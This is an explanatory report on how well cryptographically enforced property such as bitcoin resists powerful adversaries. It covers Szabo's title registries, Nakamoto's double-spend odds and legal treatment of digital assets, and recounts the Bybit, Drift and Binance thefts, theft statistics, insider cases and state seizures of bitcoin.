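# How well cryptographically enforced property survives powerful adversaries

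## How code enforces ownership, and what it means for ownership to survive

Cryptographically enforced property belongs, in practice, to whoever can produce a valid digital signature for it. The best-known example is Bitcoin, a digital money that has run since 2009. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of a ledger, or blockchain, that records who may spend which bitcoins, and each computer rejects any transfer that lacks the right signature. No bank, land registry or court decides who may spend them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes such ledgers as tamper-evident and tamper-resistant, and adds that nobody can change a recorded transaction undetected "under ideal operation of the blockchain network". Operation is often far from ideal, and a government, a rich attacker or an employee with access may want to take the property or stop its owner from using it. AI systems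 more capable than people raise the same worry, and courts and police might offer little protection against them.

Two numbers take the place of a title deed. The private key is a secret number, 256 random bits in bitcoin's case, that lets its holder sign transfers. Software computes the public key from the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check the signatures. The scheme depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one. International Business Times' *Bitcoin's Quantum Computing Threat Is Back in Focus* (2026) covers renewed concern that powerful quantum computers could undermine the mathematics behind the signatures.

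### Szabo's property club

The idea is about a decade older than bitcoin. In *Secure Property Titles with Owner Authority*, Nick Szabo (1998), the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract", observed that in times of oppression people had often confiscated land by forging or destroying the public records. He argued that moving the records to a central computer would make this worse, because insiders are the most common source of such attacks.

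Szabo proposed that a group of computers, a "property club", keep copies of one public database of titles. Each title names a piece of property and its current owner's public key. It carries the previous owner's signature and the chain of all earlier titles. Szabo wanted an owner to be able to transfer a title to only one person, and he wanted the computers running the database to be unable to forge or block a transfer.

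He could fully guarantee only the ban on forgery. No group of servers, however large, can produce the owner's signature without her private key. For the rest he relied on earlier work on databases with malicious members, which tolerates *f* bad servers out of *n* as long as *n* is greater than 4*f*. A quarter of the servers, acting together, can therefore block a transfer. The honest members can then leave with the old titles and found a new club, and outsiders can check the signed records to see which group followed the rules. Blockchain users would now call this a fork, a change to a network's rules or record that can split the network in two.

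"Thugs can still take physical property by force," Szabo acknowledged, and he left it to others to work out how to make people respect the titles. He also saw that a registry can stop matching the facts, as when squatters settle land that the records assign to someone else. Writing more facts about the physical world into the rules would help, but it would make the titles harder to audit and less secure.

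### One payment, from key to buried block

A property club needs a membership list, because a threshold such as "a quarter of the servers" is meaningless if an attacker can add servers at will. In *Bitcoin* (2008), the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto removed the need for a list by counting computing power instead of machines. The example below follows a single payment from Alice to Bob under that design.

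Bob generates a private key and computes the public key from it. He needs nobody's permission, and he can do this on a computer that has never been online. He then sends Alice an address, which is a short fingerprint of the public key.

Alice's wallet, the software or device that stores her private key, then writes the transaction. A bitcoin balance is a set of earlier payments that nobody has yet spent, each with a condition for spending it, usually a signature from a particular key. Alice's transaction points to one of these payments, meets its condition with her signature, and attaches a new condition that only Bob's key can meet. Her signature covers the source, amount and destination, so changing any of them invalidates it. Only the person with the private key needs to cooperate, so a burglar who has copied the key can produce an equally valid signature. To guard against this, some owners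 use a multisignature wallet, which requires several separate keys, say two out of three, to approve a transfer.

Alice then broadcasts the transaction by sending it to a few of the network's computers, or nodes, which check it and pass it on. It doesn't have to reach every node, but she needs an internet connection and some nodes that will relay it. Nodes on the default settings don't relay certain unusual transactions, even valid ones. Bob should not hand over any goods yet, because Alice could sign a second transaction that sends the same coins back to herself. According to *Payment Processing*, a chapter of bitcoin's developer guide, nobody can be sure which of the two will enter the ledger.

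Miners decide which transactions are recorded. A miner gathers transactions into a block and spends computing power searching, by trial and error, for a number that gives the block a rare kind of fingerprint. Every 2,016 blocks, the network adjusts the difficulty so that one block appears about every ten minutes. The miner who finds a block collects new coins plus the fees in it. No rule obliges miners to include any payment, as the guide's chapter *Block Chain* makes clear, so Alice's fee is there to induce them. Her payment is recorded only if a miner willing to include it finds a block. Most miners join pools, which combine their power and usually choose the transactions for them, so far fewer parties make that choice than there are miners.

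Each node then checks the new block for itself and rejects it if it contains even one bad signature or already-spent coin, so miners cannot pay themselves out of Alice's balance. Other miners show that they accept the block by building the next one on top of it.

Every block contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so to change an old payment an attacker must redo its block and every later one, then overtake the honest miners. Nakamoto calculated the odds of this from the attacker's share of computing power, *q*, and the honest share, *p*. If *q* is at least as large as *p*, the attacker eventually catches up from any distance. If it is smaller, the chance of catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)^*z*. An attacker with a tenth of the power who is six blocks behind has a one in 531,441 chance. But a real attacker would start mining in secret as soon as he had paid, and might be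 lucky early on. Nakamoto therefore modelled the attacker's progress while the recipient waits for *z* blocks as a Poisson distribution with mean *zq*/*p*, and averaged the odds over it. This raises the risk after six blocks to about one in 4,100.

*Payment Processing* recommends waiting for six blocks, about an hour, for large payments, though it calls the number somewhat arbitrary. The safe number depends heavily on the attacker's share of the computing power. An attacker with 30% still succeeds almost 18% of the time after five blocks, and Bob would have to wait for 24 blocks, about four hours, to push the risk below one in a thousand. If the attacker had 45%, Bob would have to wait for 340 blocks, more than two days.

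Even a majority attacker cannot create coins from nothing or take coins that were never his, because nodes would reject blocks that did so. He can undo his own recent payments through a reorganisation, which replaces recent blocks with a competing set, and he can keep other people's payments out of the chain. Nakamoto expected him to refrain, since he would earn more by mining honestly than by wrecking the system that gives his coins their value. That argument is sensible for a greedy attacker but has little force against one who wants the damage, as a hostile state might.

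People can change the rules that govern all these steps. The contributors to Bitcoin Core (2016), the project descended from Nakamoto's original program, say they release software for users to consider. A soft fork is a rule change compatible with the old software. Nodes that haven't upgraded still accept the new blocks, and the network stays whole if upgraded miners have most of the computing power. After a hard fork, old nodes reject the new blocks, and the ledger splits in two if enough people stay with the old software. In bitcoin's first two years, Nakamoto made several soft forks just by releasing a new version. Later ones typically waited until miners with 75% or 95% of the computing power had signalled they were ready.

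Some other networks, including Ethereum, have replaced miners with validators, who lock up coins (a stake) for the right to propose and approve blocks. Ethereum also popularised the smart contract, a program on a ledger that holds assets and releases them by its own rules. According to NIST, open networks with either miners or validators strongly resist censorship (the omission of valid transactions from blocks) because it is "difficult for any single actor to censor transactions or rewrite history". This does not rule out a few actors doing so together.

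### The same transfer under the law

In law, by contrast, the record of title is only evidence of ownership, and a judge can overrule it on learning that a signature was forged or that someone signed at gunpoint. If a seller sells one house to two buyers, a court decides which of them gets it, police enforce the judgment, and the other buyer can claim damages. A ledger prevents the double sale by recording only one of the transfers, but no step in Alice's payment lets anyone check whether she signed freely.

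*Property Without Law* (Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four legal scholars, argues that smart contracts let private parties build "de facto property rights". Ordinarily a contract binds only the people who made it, while a property right binds everyone who later acquires the thing, and the state controls which rights get that stronger status. Code can achieve a similar effect without the state, because a program attached to a digital asset can impose a condition on the buyer and copy it into every later sale. Code can also change who has to go to court. Normally the person let down by a broken promise sues, but when code carries out the promise automatically, the person who made it must sue to undo the result.

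Bechtold and colleagues' best example also shows the limit of automatic enforcement. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital art tokens, offered a contract that paid the artist a royalty at each resale. Within months, buyers were avoiding the royalty by wrapping the token inside a new one that had no royalty clause and selling the new one on a platform that charged no fees. The original never moved, so the clause never took effect. OpenSea, which also faced a shrinking market and enforcement action by the US securities regulator, shut the scheme down in February 2024. The example fits poorly with the claim in their abstract that automatic enforcement makes breach impossible, though they later add "at least in theory". They conclude that the state will still have to close loopholes and restrain abuses.

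Lawmakers have been bringing digital assets into ordinary property law. UNIDROIT (2022), an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law, bases its principles on "control", which means the exclusive ability to transfer the asset, the exclusive ability to prevent others from benefiting from it, and the ability to benefit from it oneself. Exclusivity is fragile because a thief who copies a private key ends it before moving any coins. Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 makes it easier for courts to treat such assets as personal property (Law Commission, 2025). The law firm SHMA says this matters for theft and fraud, security for loans, trusts, insolvency and inheritance. In most of these situations, a signature alone cannot settle who ought to have the asset.

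### What the key controls, and who holds it

A bitcoin is a native asset. It exists only on the ledger, so whoever controls the entry controls the whole asset. Other tokens stand for something outside the ledger, such as dollars in a bank, a house or a share. A stablecoin, for instance, is meant to hold a fixed price, usually because a company promises to redeem it for dollars. The signature controls the token, but the token's link to the dollars depends on the company and the law that binds it. UNIDROIT leaves that link to other law as well. This is another case of Szabo's squatter problem, because a flawless record of who owns the token does not force the issuer to pay.

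Many owners leave their coins with a custodian, a firm such as an exchange that holds private keys for its customers. On the ledger, the coins belong to the firm, and the customer has a claim against the firm that only a court can enforce. Owners who hold their own keys, an arrangement called self-custody, don't rely on a firm but must protect themselves against thieves alone.

### The adversaries

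A state with legal power works openly, through its own courts. It can order owners, custodians, token issuers and miners on its territory to act, and punish those who refuse. Its power is limited by geography, because it needs someone within reach who can do what it wants.

A state can also steal from people over whom it has no lawful authority. It then has to break in like any other thief, but its salaried staff need not fear arrest at home. A large private attacker, such as a criminal group or a company, has money, computing power or a big stake, but no legal authority. An insider, such as an exchange employee, a contract's programmer or the operator of a mining pool, needs no money because he already has access that the system depends on. One attack can involve several of these kinds of attacker. NIST describes North Koreans who took jobs at cryptocurrency firms and used their access to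 enable large thefts, which made them both insiders and agents of a thieving state.

A superhuman AI is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at the tasks an attack or defence needs. Its skill sets it apart from the other adversaries, which differ mainly in their position. It would start without a police force or a password and would have to acquire any access it wanted. It could also work for any of the other adversaries, or for the owner.

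### Five ways to lose

In the rest of this report, ownership survives an attack if the owner can still move the asset afterwards on a ledger that other people accept, and the asset is worth nearly as much as before. Ownership can fail to survive in five ways.

| Loss | What happens | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone with no right to the asset takes it, by stealing a key, deceiving or threatening the owner, or exploiting a flaw in a contract | A valid transfer |
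| Lawful seizure | A state takes the asset under legal authority | Usually a valid transfer |
| Blocked transfer | The owner has the key but cannot get a payment accepted | Nothing |
| Rewritten record | Participants replace blocks or change the rules, and a holding or payment disappears | A different history |
| Loss of value | The asset stays put but buys little or nothing | No change |

Theft and lawful seizure can look identical on the ledger. The difference is legal, and sometimes depends on whose law applies. When an issuer freezes a stablecoin at a government's request, the owner faces a blocked transfer, which becomes a seizure once the government takes the money. When thieves rob an exchange, the ledger records a theft from the firm, but the customers' losses depend on how much the firm can repay. An owner who loses a private key also loses the asset, but the table omits that case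 because no adversary caused the loss.

Loss of value is the hardest of the five to attribute to anyone. No rule in bitcoin's code sets its price, and *Payment Processing* notes that many merchants sell their coins soon after receiving them because they fear the price will fall. An attacker who frightened enough holders into selling could ruin an owner without interfering with her key, her transactions or any block.

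## Stolen keys: state hackers, exchanges and insiders

Thieves have taken most of the value stolen from cryptographic property by gaining the power to sign for it. Some copied a private key, some broke into the machines that request signatures, and some tricked a keyholder into approving the wrong transaction. Each time, the network received a valid signature and carried out the transfer. The two largest thefts on record, from the exchanges Bybit in 2025 and Binance in 2026, both happened this way, without the thieves having to break the mathematics of the signatures.

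### How owners guard a key

Malicious software on a laptop can copy any key stored there. A hardware wallet is a small, inexpensive device that stores the key and signs transactions internally, so a thief who controls the laptop can't copy the key. The thief can still request a signature, but the owner reads the transaction on the device's own screen and has to press a button to approve it.

Offline storage, often called a cold wallet, keeps the key on equipment that never connects to the internet. Someone has to carry each unsigned transaction to it and bring the signed one back, so a remote intruder cannot request signatures at will. This is too slow for everyday business, so exchanges tend to hold most coins in cold wallets and pay customers from hot wallets, whose signing machines are online.

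A multisignature wallet protects against the loss or theft of a single key. Suppose a wallet requires two of its three keys, and a thief has a 1% chance per year of stealing each one. If the thefts are independent, his yearly chance of getting at least two keys is about 0.03%, or one in 3,400. The improvement is smaller if the signers share a weakness. If they all read their transactions from the same web page, and there is a 0.5% chance per year that someone tampers with it, the yearly risk is at least 0.5% however many signers the owner adds.

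All three methods protect the key, but the signer still relies on a screen to learn what a transaction will do. A hardware wallet can show the amount and destination of a plain bitcoin payment. An instruction to a smart contract is harder to display because its effect depends on the contract's program, and many devices show only a fingerprint of the instruction, which no human can interpret. A signer who has been deceived about the instruction will still fetch the offline device, check that the right number of colleagues have approved, and sign.

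### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit, which is based in Dubai, had all three protections. It kept a large store of ether, Ethereum's native asset, in an offline multisignature wallet, and the signers used hardware devices. The wallet was a smart contract supplied by Safe.

According to the FBI, as reported by Fortune (2026), the attackers first compromised the laptop of a software developer at the supplier and stole the developer's credentials. They used this access to alter the web page on which Safe's customers prepare and approve transactions. Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms that Bybit hired, traced the theft to this altered code, which targeted only Bybit's wallet.

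The signers all depended on the same service. According to a technical analysis by the security consultancy NCC Group, one signer's browser sends the transaction's details and a signature to Safe's server, which stores them for later use. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff set out to transfer funds from the cold wallet to a "warm" wallet kept for more frequent use. ThreatCluster, a site that summarises security reports, calls this transfer routine. The page showed them that transfer, but the transaction they signed replaced the program governing the cold wallet with one the attackers controlled. The attackers then emptied the wallet without needing any further signatures from Bybit.

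Estimates of Bybit's loss range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, partly because the price of ether was changing. The exchange borrowed and bought enough ether to replace what was stolen and kept paying withdrawals, so its customers lost nothing. Calls to reverse the theft on the ledger failed.

### Drift, April 2026

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million in April 2026 through a similar deception. TRM Labs, a firm that traces payments on blockchains, found that members of the small group who jointly controlled Drift's settings had signed transactions in advance without knowing what they would allow. The changes took effect without a compulsory waiting period, so nobody had time to notice and cancel them. Researchers cited in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) described weeks of targeted manipulation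 and face-to-face meetings with the victims. Some of the researchers suspect that AI helped, but this is unconfirmed.

Better keys would not have prevented the thefts from Bybit or Drift. A signer can decode each transaction on a second computer that does not rely on the supplier's web page. A contract can impose a delay of a day or more on any change to who controls it, and can cap how much leaves in an hour. Delays and caps also restrict the honest owner in an emergency, and a delay helps only if someone competent is watching during it.

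### Binance, October 2026

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, more than four times as much as Bybit lost. It published a review of the theft five days later.

According to the review, the campaign began in June. An engineer who worked on the wallet systems installed a tampered package while looking for an AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the laptop and reset the engineer's credentials. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that by then the attackers had learned important information about the engineer and the rest of the team.

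Basis Desk's *Binance Details $6.34B Hot Wallet Exploit Path* (2026), an AI-written news summary of the review, describes the later steps. In September a supposed recruiter approached a second engineer about an executive job, held a live video interview and set a test assignment. The engineer downloaded the assignment files onto a company computer, and they contained malware that Binance's monitoring tools missed. By 20 October the attackers had used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the machines of the first engineer and a third colleague. There they found a credential that let them install software inside the wallet system.

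They installed their own program on 29 October, and at 20:05 UTC it began submitting withdrawals, which Binance's signing service signed. Binance told customers that night in its *Security Incident Update*, "We have found no evidence of any wallet private key leak," and the later account is consistent with this. The hot wallets used multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold a fragment of a key and sign together, so the whole key never exists in one place. This is a good defence against copying a key, but these thieves didn't need a copy because they could send requests to the signing service.

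The attackers then had the same signing service approve 50 transactions that gave an outside contract partial authority over one of Binance's Ethereum hot wallets. That authority outlasted the attackers' own access, and suspending withdrawals on the exchange could not cancel it, because the contract did not go through the exchange's withdrawal system. The transactions used EIP-7702, a feature Ethereum has had since 2025 that lets an ordinary account hand authority to a smart contract. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contract code, had already included exploits involving this feature in its review of 2025.

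Binance had to produce new signatures from the wallet to cancel the authority, but no engineer held a complete key. This arrangement protected the keys from thieves, but it also slowed the response, because the team had to write a special procedure for the joint signing machines while money was leaving. The last theft, of 2,961.9 ether, cleared at 23:56, and the team finished cancelling the authority at 00:10, about four hours after the first withdrawal.

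The account of the theft has gaps. Binance first pointed to a single compromised laptop, then within days spoke of "additional points of breach". Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers' tools had destroyed themselves and their traces as they went (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The coins that Basis Desk lists, including 18,270 bitcoins and 233 million XRP, were worth only about $1.8 billion at early November prices, so most of the loss must have been in assets or transfers missing from the list. Binance has commissioned an outside review, which may fill the gaps.

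The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the Binance hack on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group that the FBI also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. TRM Labs reached the same conclusion "with high confidence", according to EconoTimes' *Binance Pledges to Cover $6.3 Billion Loss After Hot-Wallet Hack* (2026). North Korea denies involvement. Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts to get in during 2026, but a state with salaried hackers can fail dozens of times and still come out billions ahead.

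### Where the $6.3 billion went

In the first few days, the thieves made about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, moving the funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to Elliptic, another tracing firm. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, says TraderTraitor usually sells what it steals at once to Chinese money launderers, who take on the risk that the funds will be frozen. The FBI asked the industry to block the thieves' addresses, but several platforms answered that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone.

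Within hours of the attack, Binance said its partners had frozen about $3 billion. The Secret Service said it had started work with the industry and the Justice Department within minutes of the attack. The $3 billion includes freezes by several parties and does not show how much the Secret Service froze (EconoTimes, *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack*, 2026). Two weeks later, Sinkewicz's *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (2026) put the amount frozen by US authorities at more than $2.7 billion.

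By 22 November, $2.85 billion in coins was frozen and another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The thieves had put $149 million through coinjoins, which are joint transactions that mix many people's bitcoins to hide who paid whom. Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered. Frozen coins have not been returned to anyone. The FBI has also seized more than $1.2 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026). The seized coins may well be part of the frozen ones, so the two sums should not be added.

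The company bore the loss, having promised on the first night to cover everything from its own money and its emergency fund, SAFU. Reports of how quickly it refilled the wallets conflict. The review says it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, while Binance's other updates gave 90% for that day and about 95% for 2 November. Customers suffered no theft, but they could not deposit or withdraw for about three days, until Sunday 1 November.

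Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, a banking trade body, said the security of users' own devices would have helped determine whether the attackers targeted their wallets. That doesn't fit Binance's account, in which the attackers emptied the exchange's own hot wallets. Careful customers were as exposed as careless ones, and both depended on Binance having enough money to cover their losses.

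### How much thieves take in a year

The blockchain analytics company Chainalysis put cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at about $3.4 billion. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that North Korea took roughly 59% of that, or $2 billion. A 2026 report from the security company CrowdStrike gives $2.02 billion, up 51% on the year before, but Chainalysis had published the same two numbers in December, so CrowdStrike's figure is probably not an independent count. Chainalysis's competitor Elliptic also estimates about $2 billion, which took its running total for North Korea past $6 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026).

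No full count of 2026 losses exists yet, but published estimates of North Korea's share allow a rough one. Decrypt's *North Korean Hackers Have Stolen $6 Billion in Crypto* reports that North Korean groups took $577 million in April from two platforms, Drift and KelpDAO. TRM Labs put North Korea's share of losses in the first four months at 76%, and Chainalysis said in early November that it was behind almost 90% of the year's losses. The Binance theft, the two April thefts and a $387 million theft that the exchange Bitget blamed on North Korea add up to about $7.3 billion. If that is almost 90% of the year's losses, the total would be a little over $8 billion.

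| Period | Who counted | Total stolen | North Korea's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Chainalysis | $3.4 billion | 59% |
| January to April 2026 | TRM Labs | about $760 million (implied) | 76% |
| 2026 to early November | Chainalysis | about $8 billion (implied) | almost 90% |

One theft can dominate such figures. Chainalysis says the average loss in a North Korean attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. If the country's total for 2026 was about $7.3 billion, that average implies around 40 attacks. Without the Binance theft, the average would then be nearer $25 million, half the 2021 figure, so the typical attack may not have grown.

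TRM Labs attributed more than 80% of the value stolen in the first half of 2025 to what it calls infrastructure attacks, including stolen keys, compromised signing systems and tampered web pages. Flaws in contract code accounted for about 12%. In 2026 Binance alone makes up more than three-quarters of the implied total. A count of incidents would look very different. DefiLlama, a data site, logged about 70 exploits of decentralised finance (financial services run by smart contracts) in the second quarter of 2026, with losses of $746 million. Drift and KelpDAO accounted for $577 million of that, and the other 68 or so averaged about $2.5 million each.

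Published totals differ. Immunefi, which runs reward programmes for people who report software flaws, counted about $1.5 billion in losses for 2024, while Chainalysis counted $2.2 billion. Firms differ on whether to include thefts from individuals and frauds in which the founders run off with the money. They may also price the coins on different days, or learn about a theft only after publishing. North Korea's share also depends on what is included. Its $2 billion was 59% of everything Chainalysis counted in 2025, but about 75% if thefts from personal wallets are left out.

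Loss tallies that count different numbers of incidents sometimes reach nearly the same total. EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026) compares two tallies for October 2026, one with 45 incidents and the other with 56. Their totals of nearly $6.5 billion differ by about $11 million, because the Binance incident accounts for almost all of the losses in both.

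### Insiders

The intruders at Binance gained access like an employee's, with company machines and credentials. Employees start with that access, and North Korea has also placed its own people in jobs at cryptocurrency firms.

Coinbase, the largest American exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support staff outside the United States to copy customer records. The staff had no access to private keys or passwords and could not move coins. They could see names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, which the criminals wanted so that they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them coins. The criminals also demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest, and promised to repay customers who had been tricked into sending coins. It estimated the total cost at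 between $180 million and $400 million. The breach affected fewer than 1% of its monthly customers, but criminals could use the stolen balances to target those with the most coins, and the home addresses to threaten customers in person.

The second case involves coins that the US government had seized from criminals. In January 2026 ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, alleged that a relative of the head of a government contractor had taken more than $40 million from wallets holding such coins. The contractor helped the US Marshals Service manage and sell seized assets. If the allegation is right, the government used its legal power to take the coins but then failed to keep them secure.

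Multisignature wallets protect against insiders better than hardware devices or offline storage do, because a dishonest employee with one key needs accomplices to move the funds. They offer little protection in a case like Coinbase's, in which insiders sold information and the customers made the transfers themselves.

### Holding one's own keys

With self-custody, an exchange, its engineers and its support staff can't lose the owner's coins, but thieves can still steal them from the owner. Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, affecting about 80,000 victims, who lost an average of about $9,000 each. The thefts totaled $713 million, down from $1.5 billion in 2024 and about half of what attackers took from Bybit in one transaction.

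These numbers do not show that self-custody is safer. Nobody knows how many people hold their own keys or how much they hold, so their rate of loss cannot be compared with that of the exchanges. An individual who loses $9,000 may tell no one, whereas a theft from an exchange is visible on the ledger within minutes. Chainalysis's count also leaves out coins whose owners lost the key or died without passing it on.

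The tricks are familiar from the exchange cases. A hardware wallet usually comes with a backup, a list of 12 or 24 words that anyone can use to reconstruct the key. Thieves pose as support staff to get people to type in the words. In 2024 US prosecutors charged two men with taking more than $230 million in bitcoin from one victim in Washington, largely by impersonating technical support over the phone.

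Whether victims of theft get their money back depends largely on who covers the loss. Bybit and Binance could afford to repay their customers and chose to do so. Customers of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoins, waited about ten years for partial repayment through a Japanese court. A person who holds her own keys has no company to cover the loss, and she recovers her coins only if the police or an issuer can intercept them before the thief cashes out.

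A large exchange may protect a small holder from an ordinary thief better than self-custody does, as long as the exchange stays solvent. But a determined state has more to gain from attacking the exchange. The average North Korean theft in Chainalysis's data, $185 million, is about 20,000 times the average personal wallet loss of $9,000, and a four-month campaign of fake interviews would not be worth running for the smaller sum. This gives small self-custodians some safety, which would shrink if a skilled attacker's time became less expensive.

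## Seizure and coercion: when the state or a criminal reaches the owner

A government that wants someone's bitcoin needs a valid signature, just as a thief does. A court order can't change the ledger, so investigators have to find whoever holds the key and either take it or get that person to sign. They have done this many times, often by tracing the owner through the public ledger.

### Tracing coins to a person

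Anyone can follow a bitcoin from one address to the next, but the ledger contains no names. To identify an owner, analysts first group addresses that seem to belong to the same person. For example, a transaction that spends coins from four addresses needs a signature for each, so one person probably holds all four keys. The analysts then look for a payment between the group and a business that has its customers' names, usually an exchange, and ask a court to make the exchange name the account holder. In 2017 a US court ordered Coinbase to give the tax authority records on more than 14,000 account holders.

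The US Justice Department's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025) alleges that Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, ran compounds where forced labourers defrauded people online, and laundered the proceeds partly through a bitcoin mining business called LuBian. One address in the case carried the note "Lubian.com" on the ledger, and three others had spent coins jointly with it. New coins normally make up more than 80% of what a mining operation's addresses receive, but they made up only 30% at LuBian's. FBI analysts also found that someone had split money from an exchange across 27 addresses and recombined it in one. The dates and amounts closely matched mining income that had reached the same address by a similar route. The FBI concluded that someone was passing off exchange money as mining income.

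These inferences can be wrong. Coinjoins, which the Binance thieves used, are designed to defeat the joint-spending rule by having strangers sign a transaction together. Tracing also doesn't enable an agent to spend the coins, even when the agent knows which address holds them and who owns it.

### Getting the key

Coins at an exchange are the easiest to take, because the firm holds the keys and a court can order it to sign a transfer. This only works on firms that obey the court. In a footnote to a complaint, US prosecutors describe a China-based exchange that does not respond to American legal process and is therefore popular with criminals.

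To seize coins in self-custody, police usually look for a device or a backup. FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, in a San Francisco library in 2013. They grabbed his laptop while it was unlocked and found about 144,000 bitcoin on it. James Zhong took about 50,000 bitcoin from Silk Road in 2012 by exploiting a flaw in its withdrawal system. Nine years later, when the coins were worth $3.4 billion, agents searched his house in Georgia and found the keys in an underfloor safe and on a small computer inside a popcorn tin.

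Ilya Lichtenstein stole 119,754 bitcoin from the Bitfinex exchange in 2016 and kept private keys in an encrypted file in his cloud storage. In early 2022, investigators with a warrant for that storage decrypted the file, which listed about 2,000 addresses and their keys, and used it to seize more than 94,000 bitcoin. They got past the file's protection and did not need to attack the signatures. Such protection is often only as strong as a password.

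Some owners give up their coins by agreement. In 2020 another Silk Road hacker, whom court papers call Individual X, signed over about 69,370 bitcoin. Other people claimed those coins, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed their claims in its *Order Granting Motions to Strike Claims, Denying Motion to Intervene* (2022). Raheim Hamilton, a founder of the drug market Empire Market, agreed to forfeit about 1,230 bitcoin and still received 40 years in prison, according to *Sentenced to 40 Years* (2026) by the Chinese financial site JRJ.

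Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid hackers 75 bitcoin in May 2021, and within a month the FBI had recovered 63.7 of them. An agent stated in an affidavit that the bureau had the private key for the address that held them, but did not explain how the bureau got the key, and the method is unknown.

| Case | Bitcoin | How the state gained control |
|---|---|---|
| Ulbricht, 2013 | about 144,000 | Unlocked laptop |
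| Qian Zhimin, from 2018 | more than 61,000 | Devices found in searches |
| Individual X, 2020 | about 69,370 | Signed agreement |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 63.7 | Undisclosed |
| Zhong, 2021 | about 50,676 | House search |
| Bitfinex, 2022 | more than 94,000 | Keys in cloud storage |
| Prince Group, announced 2025 | about 127,271 | Undisclosed |
| Empire Market, 2026 | about 1,230 | Agreement with the defendant |

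These seizures total nearly 550,000 bitcoin. The US government has not revealed how it obtained the keys to almost a quarter of that bitcoin.

Seizing coins does not settle who legally owns them. US agents took about 89.9 bitcoin from a man's hardware wallet, and the government asked the US District Court for the Western District of Texas to make the seizure permanent. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022), the court let the government keep a $120,000 cheque but refused to award it the bitcoin or anything else without a trial.

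### The Qian Zhimin coins

Between 2014 and 2017 Qian Zhimin's company in Tianjin raised about 40 billion yuan from the Chinese public by selling fake investments, and she turned part of the money into bitcoin. About 102,000 investors lost nearly 20 billion yuan, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily's *Over 100,000 Chinese Victims Behind Bitcoin Seized by Britain* (2026). Qian fled to Britain on a false passport. In 2018 she tried to buy a £23.5 million London house with bitcoin, and the compulsory money-laundering checks on the purchase alerted the authorities. Police searched her home, took her devices and eventually got into wallets holding more than 61,000 bitcoin. She pleaded guilty in 2025 and is serving a sentence of 11 years and eight months.

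Qian Zhimin's bitcoin has risen in value to about 34.5 billion yuan ($5.1 billion), well above what the victims lost. On 12 October 2026 the High Court in London ruled that Chinese law governs the victims' claims, but it did not decide who owns the coins. The victims may now get back no more than their original money plus interest, according to Caixin's *UK High Court Applies Chinese Law in Qian Zhimin Bitcoin Claims* (2026), and someone else would keep the gain. Caixin also reported in *Claims to 60,000 Bitcoin Take a New Turn* (2026) that about 16,000 claimants have to choose between appealing and withdrawing.

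China is also seeking the 61,896 bitcoin held in Britain. A Tianjin court has accepted a petition from prosecutors to confiscate them, and EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026) reports that other claimants have six months from 13 October to come forward. If the court grants the petition, its order will not move the coins, because the keys are in London and China would have to persuade Britain to sign the transfer.

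Britain must also guard the keys for as long as the dispute lasts. *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026) reports that one of its officers has gone to prison for stealing 50 seized bitcoin.

### The Prince Group coins

In October 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against Chen and filed to forfeit about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, in the largest forfeiture case in US history. According to the complaint, the coins were at 25 addresses in December 2020, and Chen himself kept the backup word lists for their keys. The complaint covers how the coins reached the government in only two sentences, which state that all of them were later transferred to "multiple additional addresses" and that the United States now has custody of them.

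The coins appear to have been stolen in between. In a motion of 10 March 2026, Chen's lawyers argued that someone emptied the wallets within two hours in December 2020. MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi’s $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire* summarises the motion, on a page where the firm also seeks scam victims as clients. The former holders paid tens of thousands of dollars in fees to send more than 1,400 messages over the ledger asking for the coins back, but nobody replied. Bloomberg's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports Elliptic's finding that the coins then did not move until June 2024.

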